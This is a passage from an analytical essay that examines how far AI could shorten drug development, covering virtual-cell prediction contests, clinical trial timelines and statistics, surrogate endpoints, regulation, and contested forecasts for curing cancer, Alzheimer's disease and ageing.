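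Choosing more informative experiments would remove whole rounds of them, as Novo Nordisk reports for molecule design. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite one projection for automated chemistry and materials laboratories in which better choice of experiments gives a 5- to 20-fold gain, robotics 2-fold and continuous operation 2- to 3-fold. If the gain from better choice carried over to biology, a programme that now needs ten rounds of three-month mouse experiments could need only one or two, and would take three to six months instead of two and a half years. The gain would probably be smaller, because biologists are likely to choose experiments that take three months more carefully than chemists choose reactions.

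### How well virtual cells predict new experiments

Simulation would save the most time if it worked. A virtual cell is a model that predicts how a cell will respond to a drug or to a change in its genes. To test one, biologists turn down a single gene in real cells, measure the activity of thousands of other genes and compare the result with the prediction. They also need to compare the model with a simple baseline, such as predicting the average response every time, because a model that does no better than the average has learned little about the particular gene.

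In the 2025 round of a yearly contest run by the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, AI models had to predict the effects of turning down genes in human stem cells, after training on the effects of turning down other genes in the same cells. The *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that the models did not consistently beat simple baselines, and that almost all did worse than the baseline on average error across all genes. That measure is noisy, and teams had little reason to improve on it because the scoring did not penalise results worse than the baseline. Even so, the winning team found that AI alone did not reliably beat statistical methods on two of the three measures, and it combined the two approaches.

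The 2026 contest tested models on cell lines whose responses were entirely absent from their training data. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) explains that this is closer to what biologists need, because many human cells are rare, die outside the body or change in a dish. DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) reports that the leading teams started from real experiments on the same genes in other cells and adjusted the results to fit the new cell lines. They could do this because public data from other cell lines already covered nearly all of the 300 genes.

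The adjustment was the weak part. When biologists turned down the same gene in different cell lines, the responses had a similarity of 0.55. The similarity was between 0.77 and 0.89 in the predictions of ten leading models, so the models missed much of the difference between kinds of cell. They also predicted too many effects: a typical change affected 22 to 44 genes significantly, but the winning model predicted about 500. David Burke, an adviser to the institute, said that the models do not yet add much to a real measurement from another cell line.

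The sequencing company Illumina won with a score of 0.44, against 0.33 for second place. Illumina (2026) credits its Billion Cell Atlas, a collection of experiments on more than 200 disease-related cell lines. Two independent researchers came second after cleaning and combining public data from 128 studies. Both teams succeeded largely through their work on data, which fits the argument that a lack of data limits these models more than a lack of intelligence does. The atlas also shows that researchers can build a large archive of cell data fairly quickly when they decide to.

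A newer language model, CellGemma, does better against the baseline of predicting the average response. Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues trained it on 564 million cell profiles and tested it in 32 settings with drugs, genes or cells absent from its training data (*Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma*, 2026). Results vary between repeated experiments, which limits how accurate any prediction can be, so the researchers scored each method by the share of the achievable signal it recovered. CellGemma recovered 49 percent and the baseline 33 percent, which means CellGemma captured about a quarter of the signal that the baseline missed. The best earlier model of similar breadth recovered 31 percent.

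Wang and colleagues also used the model to choose real experiments. They wanted thyroid cancer cells to display more of a protein called GPNMB, so that engineered immune cells could find and kill them. CellGemma predicted the effects of 15,000 compounds and of knocking down every gene. In the laboratory, some of the compounds it selected did raise GPNMB and helped the immune cells kill the cancer cells, although the effect varied between cell lines. A model that recovers half the signal can therefore already help researchers decide what to test, but it cannot yet replace laboratory tests, let alone tests in live animals.

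### Which waits could shrink

The two sides of this argument expect different things of the same waits.

| Wait | If researchers keep today's kinds of experiment | If AI finds good substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | Still 1 to 3 weeks | Disappears for tests that a simulation predicts reliably |
| Breeding a mouse line | 7 months, or 10 weeks if the first generation will do | Disappears if human tissue or a simulation foretells patients' response better |
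| Tumour growth | Still weeks to months | Shrinks if an early change in the tumour foretells its later growth |
| Safety dosing before the first trial | Still 1 to 2 months, including recovery | Shrinks first for familiar types of drug with known side effects |
| Effects on lifespan | Still years in mice and decades in monkeys | Shrinks only after a quicker measure has proved reliable |

Suppose a project needs a new mouse line (30 weeks), time for the animals to develop the disease (12 weeks), treatment (4 weeks) and safety dosing with recovery (8 weeks). Today's methods cannot avoid these 54 weeks. If eight weeks of experiments on human tissue replaced everything except the safety tests, the wait would fall to 16 weeks. For the 12.5-year drug, with the rest of the early work 25 times faster, this would reduce the total from 8.7 years to 8.0 if trials still took seven and a half years, or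 from 2.2 years to about 1.5 if they took one year.

A human-tissue test or a simulation could predict only modestly well whether a drug works and still do better than a mouse, because most drugs fail in clinical trials although nearly all of them had looked good in animals. This argument does not carry over to safety, because the failure rate leaves out the dangerous drugs that animal tests kept out of human trials. Regulators have nevertheless begun to accept substitutes for animals in safety testing. US law stopped requiring animal tests before human trials at the end of 2022, and for some drugs a company can now argue from existing data that the two-year rat study would add nothing.

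Lifespan studies will be the last of these experiments to get shorter, because any quicker measure must first be checked against real lifespans. That takes about three years in mice and decades in monkeys, unless earlier studies kept enough blood and tissue from animals whose age at death is known.

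## Clinical trials

A drug that passes laboratory and animal tests must then go through three phases of trials in people. The trial sizes and lengths in the table come from the FDA's *Step 3*, a guide for drug developers. The success rates come from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* and cover 2014 to 2023.

| Stage | People | Usual length | Main purpose | Success rate |
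|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | Find a tolerable dose and the immediate side effects | 47% |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | Look for an effect and more side effects | 28% |
| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | Show a benefit and find rarer side effects | 55% |
| Regulatory review | none | About 10 months | Decide on approval | 92% |

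At these rates, 6.7 percent of drugs entering phase 1 reach the market. The phase 1 success rate has dropped from over 75 percent in 2006–08 to below 40 percent in the most recent years. Norstella attributes part of this drop to companies measuring early biological signs of an effect and dropping weak drugs sooner, which saves them the cost of larger trials. Success rates in phases 2 and 3 have also fallen, though by less, as companies take on harder diseases and compete in crowded fields.

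### Where ten years go

Even the longest usual lengths add up to only about eight years with review, but the median in 2025 was ten. Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), an article by an IQVIA executive, puts the 2024 figure at 8.9 years. Much of the time goes on work around the trials:

- Permission to start. The FDA has 30 days to review a company's plans before the first trial, and an ethics committee must also agree.
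- Recruitment. Enrolling patients took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before.
- Treatment, follow-up and analysis. Their length depends on the disease and the endpoint.
- Gaps between trials, while the company studies the results, finds money and prepares the next trial. IQVIA (2025) put these at 17 months per programme, down from 32 in 2022. The IQVIA Institute reports that they grew by three months in 2025.
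- Regulatory review. The FDA's review time has fallen from 26.6 months to 9.9 since 1992, according to OpenAI, while trials have grown longer.

If each of three trials takes 16.3 months to recruit, recruitment takes 49 of the 120 months. Gaps take about 20 months and review about 10, which leaves 41 for everything else. This breakdown is rough because the figures describe different sets of drugs and because treatment of the first patients overlaps with recruitment of the rest. Still, halving the time spent on recruitment and gaps would save almost three years without shortening any patient's follow-up.

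AI can already search medical records for suitable patients and draft the documents for the next trial. But recruitment also depends on hospital staff, and Applied Clinical Trials describes sites where trials are growing more complex without a matching increase in staff.

### Amodei's case for one-year trials

Amodei accepts that bureaucracy slows trials down, but attributes much of the delay to the drugs themselves. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need a huge study to find out whether it is worth taking. A drug that works very well needs a smaller study and can win approval more easily. He cites as a precedent the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which took nine months and, in his view, should arguably have taken about two. He bases his one-year estimate for very effective drugs on this, and thinks a few such attempts in a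 row would fit into a decade.

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) adds proposals for regulators. Drugs now typically spend seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline in the United States and Europe, and he warns that a flood of AI-designed candidates would overload it. He wants agencies to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept new methods, so that companies can use each one as soon as it works:

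- computer models of how a drug moves through the body and acts on it
- toxicity predictions that replace tests in several animal species
- better choice of doses, so that trials have to compare fewer of them
- analysis of large datasets to validate biomarkers, which are measurable signs of disease or of a drug's effect
- synthetic control arms, in which data from other patients replace some or all of the placebo group
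- new surrogate endpoints, especially for ageing and diseases of the brain
- more flexible accelerated approval for treatments that work very well

Most of these would reduce the number of studies or patients. Surrogate endpoints instead shorten the wait for a result, and accelerated approval often relies on them.

### What a larger effect does to a trial

Statisticians usually plan a trial to have 80 percent power, which means an 80 percent chance of detecting the drug's effect if it is real. For a trial that compares the average result in two equal groups, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the number of patients per group is about

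n = 16 / d²

where d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations, a measure of how much patients vary. A small effect of 0.2 requires 400 patients per group, and a large effect of 0.8 requires 25.

The next table assumes that hospitals recruit 20 patients a month. It leaves out permission, analysis and review.

| Effect (d) | Patients in both groups | Recruitment | Total if the outcome comes after 6 months | Total if it comes after 5 years |
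|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 800 | 40 months | 46 months | 100 months |
| 0.5 | 128 | 6.4 months | 12.4 months | 66.4 months |
| 0.8 | 50 | 2.5 months | 8.5 months | 62.5 months |

When the effect is large, the trial needs one-sixteenth as many patients. It then finishes 5.4 times faster if the outcome is measured at six months, much as Amodei predicts, but only 1.6 times faster if it is measured at five years, because the last patient must still be followed for five years.

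Many trials of slow diseases instead count events such as fractures or deaths, and a large effect can shorten follow-up in these trials too. They need about 31 / (ln HR)² events, where HR, the hazard ratio, is the risk with the drug divided by the risk without it. A trial needs about 630 events if the drug cuts the risk by 20 percent, and about 22 if it cuts the risk by 70 percent. If 2 percent of untreated patients have a fracture each year, a trial with 10,000 patients would need three and a half years of follow-up for the weaker drug and about two months for the stronger one. With only 1,000 patients, the trial of the stronger drug would need about 20 months.

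This assumes the drug is fully effective from the first day. A drug that takes a year to strengthen bone can't prevent many fractures in its first two months, however well it eventually works.

Safety testing also sets a minimum size and length for trials. If 25 patients take a drug, a side effect that affects one in ten people has a 7 percent chance of not appearing. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing a side effect that affects one in 1,000, researchers have to treat about 3,000 people. For drugs that people will take for years against diseases that don't threaten their lives, an international guideline from 1994 recommends data on about 1,500 people, including 300 to 600 treated for six months and at least 100 treated for a year. A trial programme that follows this guideline therefore can't finish within a year.

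Regulators accept less safety data when patients would otherwise die soon, so one-year trials are more plausible for an aggressive cancer than for high blood pressure. Superintelligent AI might also predict side effects well enough to justify smaller studies, though regulators would probably want a long record of correct predictions first.

### Why the COVID vaccines were quick

Moderna gave its vaccine to the first volunteer in March 2020 and received emergency authorisation in the United States that December. Full approval came later, after longer follow-up. Even a highly effective vaccine needed a large trial, because most volunteers would not catch the virus while it ran. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled about 43,000 people in their trial. By November, 170 of them had fallen ill with COVID-19, including 162 who had received the placebo and eight who had received the vaccine.

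Several factors account for most of the speed of COVID-19 vaccine development. The virus was spreading so fast that enough trial participants fell ill within four months of the start of phase 3 to measure the vaccines' efficacy. Protection developed within weeks of the injections, and symptoms appeared within days of infection. Governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, companies overlapped the trial phases, and regulators examined data as they arrived. Scientists had also studied related coronaviruses and mRNA for years.

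Even then, the FDA wanted about two months of safety follow-up after the last dose for at least half of the volunteers. To approve the vaccine within two months of the first injection, as Amodei suggests, regulators would have had to act before phase 3 began and rely on antibody levels or on deliberately infecting volunteers. That might have saved many lives in a pandemic, but regulators would have been choosing to accept more uncertainty.

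RECOVERY, a British trial from the same year, shows that a drug doesn't need a large effect to be tested quickly. It compared several treatments in hospital patients with COVID-19. Within about three months, it found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, lowered the share of patients who died within 28 days from 25.7 to 22.9 percent. It detected this modest effect quickly because hospitals across the country recruited thousands of patients with very little paperwork, and doctors knew each patient's outcome after four weeks.

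For slow diseases, researchers can copy the recruitment, the funding and the overlapping phases. They cannot make the outcome arrive in four weeks.

### Teslo's reply

Ruxandra Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), argues that Amodei confuses a drug's chance of proving safe and effective with the speed of its trial, which depends on recruitment, paperwork and how long the body takes to respond. Better drugs are more likely to succeed, but their trials aren't necessarily faster.

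Teslo is a geneticist who co-founded the Clinical Trial Abundance project, which campaigns for faster trials. The essay responds to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's February 2026 interview with Amodei, and quotes Amodei as saying that trials will take one year. In the transcript, Patel supposes a year, while Amodei says only that trials will go "much faster than we're used to, but not infinitely fast". The mistake matters little, since Amodei's own essay gives about a year for a drug that works very well.

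Teslo's main example is osteoporosis, which makes bones fragile, mostly in women after menopause. Researchers have an unusually good animal model for it. Rats without ovaries lose bone much as these women do, and their response to a drug predicts the human response well. Phase 3 trials of osteoporosis drugs succeed 83.7 percent of the time, compared with 57.8 percent for all diseases. Yet the trials typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion, because fractures are fairly rare even among people at high risk and also depend on age and falls. Only two drug candidates remain in late-stage development.

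The example shows that a high success rate does not make trials short. It is a weaker test of Amodei's claim, which is about drugs with very large effects. A drug that is almost certain to work still needs a large trial if it is only slightly better than the standard treatment. If AI produced an osteoporosis drug that prevented most of the fractures that current drugs don't, researchers would need to observe far fewer fractures to prove that it worked better. They would still have to wait for bones to strengthen and for any long-term side effects to appear.

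Higher success rates can also speed up trials indirectly. Currently, 72 percent of drugs fail in phase 2, so a company that started phase 3 before phase 2 ended would usually waste its money. If only 20 percent failed, overlapping the two phases would often be worth the risk and would eliminate the gap between them. So far, according to Roland, AI-enabled programmes at small companies succeed in phase 2 about as often as comparable programmes without AI, and too few have reached phase 3 to analyse.

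The length of trials also influences which drugs companies develop. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research in which blood cancers attracted 112 percent more private investment than solid tumours. The FDA accepted surrogate endpoints for about 92 percent of approvals in blood cancers and only about half in solid tumours, so trials in blood cancers were shorter and left companies more years of patent protection. The study estimated that bringing a treatment to market one year sooner raises research investment by 7 to 23 percent. Even if AI supplied good drug candidates for every disease, companies might still mainly test those whose trials have quick endpoints.

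Teslo's last argument is that AI trained mostly on data from cells and animals won't predict a drug's effects in people with near certainty without many more small early trials, each of which takes time. Researchers use these trials to learn how a drug behaves in the human body, while large phase 3 trials mainly confirm that it works. The AI that Amodei has in mind might need less human data than today's models, but it would still need some, and nobody knows how much.

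Transformer sums up the policy difference: Teslo wants more and faster early trials, while Amodei wants trials to demand less. Both want better endpoints.

### Surrogate endpoints

In osteoporosis, the obvious surrogate for fractures is bone density, which a scan can measure in every patient, whether or not they break a bone. On 19 December 2025, the FDA accepted hip bone density as a validated surrogate endpoint for trials in postmenopausal women with osteoporosis who are at risk of fracture (FDA, 2025).

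To validate a surrogate, researchers look at trials that measured both the surrogate and the real outcome. For each osteoporosis trial, they calculate how much the drug changed bone density and the number of fractures. If drugs that raise density more also prevent more fractures, researchers can work out how large a rise is needed to predict a benefit. The SABRE project did this by pooling 52 randomised trials with more than 160,000 patients, according to the University of Sheffield's *Breakthrough set to accelerate osteoporosis drug development*.

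Validating bone density as a surrogate endpoint took 12 years. *Proxy Praxis*, a case study by the think tank IFP, attributes the delay to trial data scattered among companies, a lack of funding and a cumbersome approval process, which alone took nine years. Companies had little reason to pay for the work, because any competitor can use a surrogate once the FDA has validated it. Bone density is still the only surrogate endpoint that has completed the FDA's validation programme. The agency accepts others case by case, in negotiation with individual companies.

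Even the new endpoint takes two years to measure, because it is the change in hip density after 24 months (epocrates, *FDA qualifies hip bone density as surrogate endpoint for osteoporosis drug trials*, 2026). *Monte Carlo Resampling Validates Use of Bone Mineral Density Change as Surrogate* (Dufault, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging a drug by the difference in that change between the treated and placebo groups. A follow-up of three to five years would therefore shrink to two, a speed-up factor of 1.5 to 2.5, and trials would need far fewer patients. Blood markers of bone growth and loss change within months and might predict fractures sooner. Validating them should be quicker now that the trials have been collected.

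A surrogate can also mislead. In a trial published in 1990, fluoride raised bone density in the spine by about 35 percent over four years but did not significantly reduce spinal fractures, and patients who took it had more fractures elsewhere. The new bone was dense but weak. A surrogate that works for known types of drug may therefore fail for a new type, which is a particular problem if AI invents many new kinds of treatment.

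Where regulators trust a surrogate, it can save a great deal of time. They authorised updated COVID-19 vaccines mainly on antibody data, without new trials that waited for people to fall ill. They could do this because earlier trials had compared antibody levels with protection. For diseases that no drug has yet slowed much, such as Alzheimer's disease, few successful trials can show whether a surrogate predicts benefit.

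### Faster starts and more flexible trials

Teslo recommends Australia's notification system for early trials. An ethics committee reviews the science and safety, and the company then needs only to notify the national regulator, which can inspect or stop the trial. In the United States, both an ethics committee and the FDA review the plans. Industry leaders told Teslo informally that Australian sites can start giving drugs to patients about twice as fast.

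This saves at most some months out of ten years for a single drug. Researchers who want to test a series of molecules in people, learning from each one, benefit more because they save that time in every round. Teslo would keep closer FDA control over high-risk treatments such as new gene therapies.

Adaptive designs let researchers change a trial while it runs, according to rules they set in advance. They can drop a dose that isn't working, move directly from phase 2 to phase 3, or stop early if the benefit is already clear. RECOVERY used such a design to add and drop treatments. When researchers stop a trial early, they collect less information on lasting benefits and late side effects. Teslo accepts that overwhelming results can end a trial early but does not regard this as a general solution.

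Synthetic control arms, which use old patient records in place of some or all of a control group, reduce the number of patients a trial needs. They work best when a drug has a large effect. If researchers knew exactly how untreated patients would fare, they could detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations with about 200 patients instead of 800. But the patients in old records may differ from those in the trial. If that difference biased the estimated effect by 0.1 standard deviations, the error would be half the size of an effect of 0.2, but only an eighth of an effect of 0.8.

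With all these changes, a drug could get through trials and review in about a year, but only if it has a large effect within three months. The schedule would allow one month for permission, three for phase 1, three for recruitment to a combined phase 2 and 3, three for treatment, and two for analysis and review. If the outcome took three years to appear, the same schedule would take 45 months.

### What AI can do and what people have to decide

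The FDA has started to change its procedures. In the same month as the bone density decision, it accepted its first AI tool for drug development, AIM-NASH, which helps assess liver disease in trials. It has used AI in its own reviews since May 2025, according to OpenAI, and has published draft guidance on how companies may use AI in their applications. Erin Delaney of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, describes a proposed FDA pilot programme in which AI would help with decisions on dose and safety in early trials. The agency also announced in June 2025 that it would give selected drugs vouchers for a review within one to two months.

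A two-month review saves about eight months. The bone density decision can save up to three years of follow-up, but only for one disease. In its guide, the FDA still asks for two large controlled trials before approval, although US law has allowed it since 1997 to accept one trial with supporting evidence.

| Delay | What AI could do | What people have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Write the application and predict risks | Whether an ethics committee's approval is enough |
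| Recruitment | Find suitable patients in medical records | Whether hospitals share records and pay staff to run trials |
| Gaps between trials | Analyse results and plan the next trial within days | Who pays for the next trial before the last one has finished |
| Follow-up | Find surrogates and test them on old trials | Whether companies must share trial data, and how much proof is enough |
| Review | Check the data within days | How much risk to accept |

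Superintelligent AI could help most with shortening follow-up, because this depends on finding good surrogate endpoints, which is a hard scientific problem. But in the bone density project, collecting data and getting approval took years, and AI cannot analyse trial results that companies do not share.

In the interview with Patel, Amodei worries that drug approval will become jammed, but he also expects regulators in rich countries to find it hard to stop a product that is clearly the best available and makes a lot of money. That may be true of a single very effective drug, whose owner has every reason to push for approval, but it is less true of a surrogate endpoint. The endpoint for osteoporosis fractures took 12 years because no company could keep the benefit for itself, even though these fractures affect half of all women over 50, according to the FDA. AI could make the analysis so cheap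 that a university or charity could pay for it, but governments may still have to require companies to release the data.

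## Forecasts for cancer, Alzheimer's disease and ageing

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic began marketing its shares with a video in which Amodei told investors that cancer, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. Constantin (2026) reported in *Doctors push back on Amodei’s claim AI will end cancer* that Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called it impossible to cure cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years. Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis, also disagreed with Amodei in an interview with the *Financial Times* later that month.

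Narasimhan's objection is more detailed. *诺华CEO质疑AI业界的治癌预期 称对缩短新药研发周期过于乐观* (赵, 2026) reports that he expects AI to shorten the average development of a drug from 12 years to eight, but thinks this will take ten years to achieve. He also hopes that 12 percent of the drugs entering human trials will eventually succeed, up from 8 percent. If he is right, the speed-up factor for one drug is 1.5, and the same number of candidates yields 1.5 times as many approvals.

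At Novartis, AI saves the most time in early discovery, which takes four years on average and could take two. The other two years would have to come from later stages, where Narasimhan sees no way to avoid testing in animals and then in people. He estimates that scientists understand about 5 percent of what happens in the human body, though nobody can measure that figure, and says that he and the AI companies disagree about how long it will take to learn the rest. Amodei assumes an AI that could do the missing research itself.

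The November 2036 deadline leaves little time for new drugs. If a drug takes eight years from the start of the project to approval, the project has to start by late 2028. If it takes 12 years, the project would have had to start in 2024.

### What each speaker has at stake

Amodei was selling shares when he made the prediction. 박 (2026) reports in *앤트로픽 CEO "암·알츠하이머 10년내 과거 유물 될 것* that Anthropic has also bought several biotech start-ups, begun its own search for drugs and opened a laboratory in San Francisco. According to Transformer, Amodei had written three months earlier that most people find the promise that AI will cure cancer "deceptive", and that the remedy was to actually cure it. In a letter to the same investors, Anthropic's seven founders made a more careful claim than the one in the video, writing that AI could bring cures for major diseases "within reach".

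Narasimhan has interests on both sides. 自由時報's *AI十年內治癒癌症太樂觀* (2026) reports that he joined Anthropic's board in April 2026. A director has little reason to play down the company's prospects during a share sale, but he also runs a company whose value depends on drugs staying hard to develop. Lauterbach, a doctor and epidemiologist by training, is a politician with no obvious commercial stake.

In 2025 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said that AI might overcome all disease within ten years. He also founded the drug company Isomorphic Labs, which raised $5 billion in November 2026 and works with Novartis, among others.

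### What Amodei predicted in 2024

EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) contrasts the video with Amodei's 2024 essay, which sets different goals for different diseases and counts time only from the arrival of powerful AI. These are the essay's main predictions for the five to ten years after that arrival.

| Condition | Prediction | Reservation |
|---|---|---|
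| Cancer | Deaths and new cases fall by 95 percent or more | Some rare, difficult cancers may remain |
| Alzheimer's disease | Prevention, perhaps by fairly simple means | Existing damage may be very hard to reverse |
| Heart disease | Much better treatment | None specific to heart disease |
| Mental illness | Cures or very effective treatment for most conditions | Conditions rooted in the brain's structure may be harder |
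| Infectious disease | Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all | Fast-evolving, drug-resistant germs may hold out |
| Ageing | Lifespan doubles to about 150 years | Nobody may know within ten years that it has doubled |

If these predictions come true, people who already have Alzheimer's will benefit much less than the phrase "relics of the past" suggests. The predicted date has hardly changed, though. In 2024, Amodei thought all this could happen in seven to 12 years if powerful AI came early, or between 2031 and 2036.

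Heart disease may be the easiest of the four problems in the video, since deaths from it have already fallen by more than half. Cancer, Alzheimer's and ageing are harder, for different reasons.

### Cancer at 2 percent a year

Amodei notes that death rates from cancer have fallen by about 2 percent a year for decades. He concludes from this that human scientists are on track to eliminate most cancer this century, and that AI could shorten the work to a few years.

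If the death rate falls by a share r every year, the share left after n years is (1 − r)^n. After a hundred years of 2 percent annual declines, the rate would be 0.98^100, or 13 percent, of today's. That is an 87 percent reduction, so "most" is fair. Amodei's own target for cancer is a 95 percent reduction, which would take ln 0.05 / ln 0.98, or about 148 years, at the same pace. A century of progress in a decade would fall short of that target.

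The American cancer death rate has also fallen by less than 2 percent a year in recent decades. The Pacific Research Institute, a think tank, cites an official report in which the rate fell by 1.5 percent a year between 2018 and 2022. Slashdot's *The Medical Revolutions That Prevented Millions of Cancer Deaths*, which quotes an article in Vox, says the age-adjusted rate has fallen by about a third since 1991, or about 1.3 percent a year over 32 years.

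| Yearly fall in the death rate | Share left after 100 years | Time to a 95 percent reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 13 percent | 148 years |
| 1.5 percent | 22 percent | 198 years |
| 1.3 percent | 27 percent | 229 years |

To fall by 95 percent in ten years, the death rate would have to drop by about 26 percent a year. At that pace, the decline since 1991 would have taken 16 months. The 26 percent figure assumes that the decline starts immediately. If the new treatments took five years to develop and test, the rate would have to fall by 45 percent a year for the remaining five.

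Much of the past decline in cancer deaths also came from reduced smoking, which AI cannot simply speed up. The Vox article names anti-smoking policy as the biggest single lifesaver. Slashdot's *Cancer Death Rates Fall One-Third in US Since 1990s*, quoting The Economist, credits reduced smoking with preventing more than three million American cancer deaths since 1975. This source of progress will run out as fewer smokers are left to quit, so the past trend is a poor guide to what medical research alone would achieve by 2100.

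Vaccination against HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer, supports Amodei better. Britain began vaccinating teenage girls in 2008, and within 15 years the rate of cervical cancer among women in their twenties had fallen by 90 percent, so a single product can nearly eliminate a cancer. But those 15 years began only after the vaccine was ready, and most older women had grown up too early to benefit.

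Amodei has similar hopes for highly selective drugs that destroy tumours at an early stage. Such a drug would prevent few deaths at first, because most people who die of cancer in the next few years already have tumours past that stage and would need better treatment instead. Amodei points to CAR-T, which has largely cured some types of leukaemia, and to treatments matched to the genes of each patient's tumour, which are possible now but take too much expert time to offer widely. AI could supply that expertise, so this is probably the part of the cancer forecast where more intelligence would help soonest.

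A forecast for "cancer" covers diseases whose trials differ greatly in length. A trial could show within months that a very effective drug works against an aggressive cancer, while a trial of whether patients stay cancer-free for five years takes at least five years.

### Javorsky's objection

In the Future of Life Institute's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer*, Emilia Javorsky, a doctor and researcher at the institute, argues that progress against cancer is limited by the complexity of biology, the quality of data and poor incentives, not by a lack of intelligence. The institute campaigns against a race to superintelligence, so it has an interest in showing that cancer patients don't need one. Javorsky also lost her father to cancer, and found that survival with his disease had barely improved in the decade since.

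In an interview with the Center for Humane Technology, Javorsky says that AI works well in medicine where somebody has measured the right thing many times. It can find breast cancer in mammograms because radiologists have labelled huge numbers of them. It can predict whether a new compound will be toxic because chemists have records of earlier compounds that harmed people. Nobody has comparable data on how a whole tumour, its blood supply and the immune system change together inside a patient. Biologists cannot calculate these changes from basic laws either. Javorsky doubts that computers covering the entire Earth could simulate one minute of a human body from physics.

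The last point matters less than it seems, because AI can predict biology without simulating every atom, as AlphaFold did. Javorsky's point about data is stronger. Even if powerful AI invented the missing instruments, as Amodei expects, researchers would still have to build them and follow patients before they had a cure. That delay could decide whether a cure arrives by 2036, but it would matter much less for a 2060 deadline.

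Javorsky also argues that science has already had an explosion of knowledge without a matching rise in new treatments. By some estimates, she says, medical knowledge doubled every 50 years in the 1950s and now doubles every 73 days, while the number of approved treatments has stayed flat. The 73-day figure cannot be literally true, since knowledge would then grow 32-fold every year. It is more plausible as an estimate of the volume of publications, which can grow without any improvement in thinking. The flat number of approvals could also mean that easy discoveries are running out. MacAskill and Moorhouse's model includes this effect, and a large increase in research effort still speeds up progress in it.

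Greater intelligence would help less with the incentive problems Javorsky describes. *F Cancer*, by Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, quotes two of her examples. New antibiotics earn little because doctors must use them sparingly to prevent resistance. The cancer drug tanespimycin was difficult to produce and had little time left on its patent, so its owner could not easily justify spending more on it. AI might have found a cheaper way to make the drug, but it could not have extended the patent. Marcus agrees with most of Javorsky's essay but thinks she underestimates the benefits of better algorithms.

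Javorsky would rather spend the money going into advanced AI directly on medicine. She compares more than $540 billion of investment in advanced AI and its infrastructure in 2026 with the $7.2 billion budget of the US National Cancer Institute, a ratio of 75 to 1. The comparison excludes what drug companies spend on cancer, and investors in data centres would not necessarily fund cancer research instead. Still, governments could pay for better data and faster trials now, which would be useful whether or not superintelligent AI arrives.

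### The record in Alzheimer's disease

About 57 million people have dementia, and 60 to 70 percent of them probably have Alzheimer's, according to the World Economic Forum's *9 recent breakthroughs in the fight against Alzheimer’s disease* (2025). That makes 34 to 40 million people with Alzheimer's. McCormick notes that the age-adjusted death rate from Alzheimer's has risen while death rates from cancer and heart disease have fallen, though part of the rise may come from doctors recording the disease more often.

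Few areas of drug development have gone worse than Alzheimer's disease. Glorioso's *The Alzheimer's Pipeline Is Finally Catching Up to the Biology* cites a review of trials from 2002 to 2012 in which 99.6 percent of candidates failed, compared with 81 percent for cancer. Since 2003, about 2 percent of candidates have succeeded in phases 2 and 3. Most researchers were trying to remove amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in patients' brains. Dozens of drugs cleared it from mice but had no detectable effect on patients' mental decline, according to Scientific American's *A Seismic Shift in Alzheimer's*.

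Newer antibodies clear amyloid plaque from human brains. The FDA approved the first, aducanumab, in 2021, although only one of its two large trials had shown a benefit. The New York Review of Books describes that benefit as a slight slowing of decline over 18 months. Its successor, lecanemab, slowed decline by 27 percent in an 18-month trial with about 1,800 people. These results suggest that amyloid plays some part in the disease, but that removing it after symptoms begin is not enough.

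The outlook for conventional research has nevertheless improved. The neurologist Adam Boxer, in the University of California's *The next big breakthroughs in Alzheimer’s science and treatment*, believes researchers are close to "very effective therapies", if not quite a cure. Glorioso is similarly hopeful. If they are right, good treatments might come in the 2030s even without superintelligent AI, and AI would save less time than the history of failure suggests.

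### How AI could help with Alzheimer's

Amodei is optimistic about Alzheimer's disease because he thinks the main obstacle is not knowing its cause, which better measuring tools could reveal. Once scientists understand the cause, he thinks fairly simple treatments may prevent the disease.

Jacob Trefethen has written essays arguing that AI will not suddenly produce a cure for Alzheimer's, although it could help researchers find one. He now directs grants at the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit parent of OpenAI, so he too has an interest in AI succeeding. Trefethen's *AI for Alzheimer's* describes the foundation's plan to give more than $100 million to six research institutions to generate new data, help design drugs and open up more possible routes to treatment. New data are especially important because the existing papers on Alzheimer's, which an AI system would learn from, are mostly about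 failed drugs and misleading results in mice.

AI can already find drug effects that were missed in completed trials. Scientists at the University of Cambridge used a model to divide the patients in a completed Alzheimer's trial by whether their disease was progressing slowly or quickly. The drug had seemed to fail, but it slowed mental decline by 46 percent in the slow group. To detect that effect, a new trial of slow progressors would need 82 patients per arm instead of 762, according to *AI Reveals a Hidden Effect in a Failed Alzheimer’s Trial*.

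If hospitals recruit 20 volunteers a month and follow each for two years, a trial of 1,524 mixed patients takes about 100 months. If half of the volunteers are slow progressors, a trial of 164 slow progressors takes about 40 months, including the same 24 months of follow-up. But the Cambridge scientists found the effect by dividing up patients after the trial had ended, and such effects often disappear when retested, so only a new trial can show whether this one is real.

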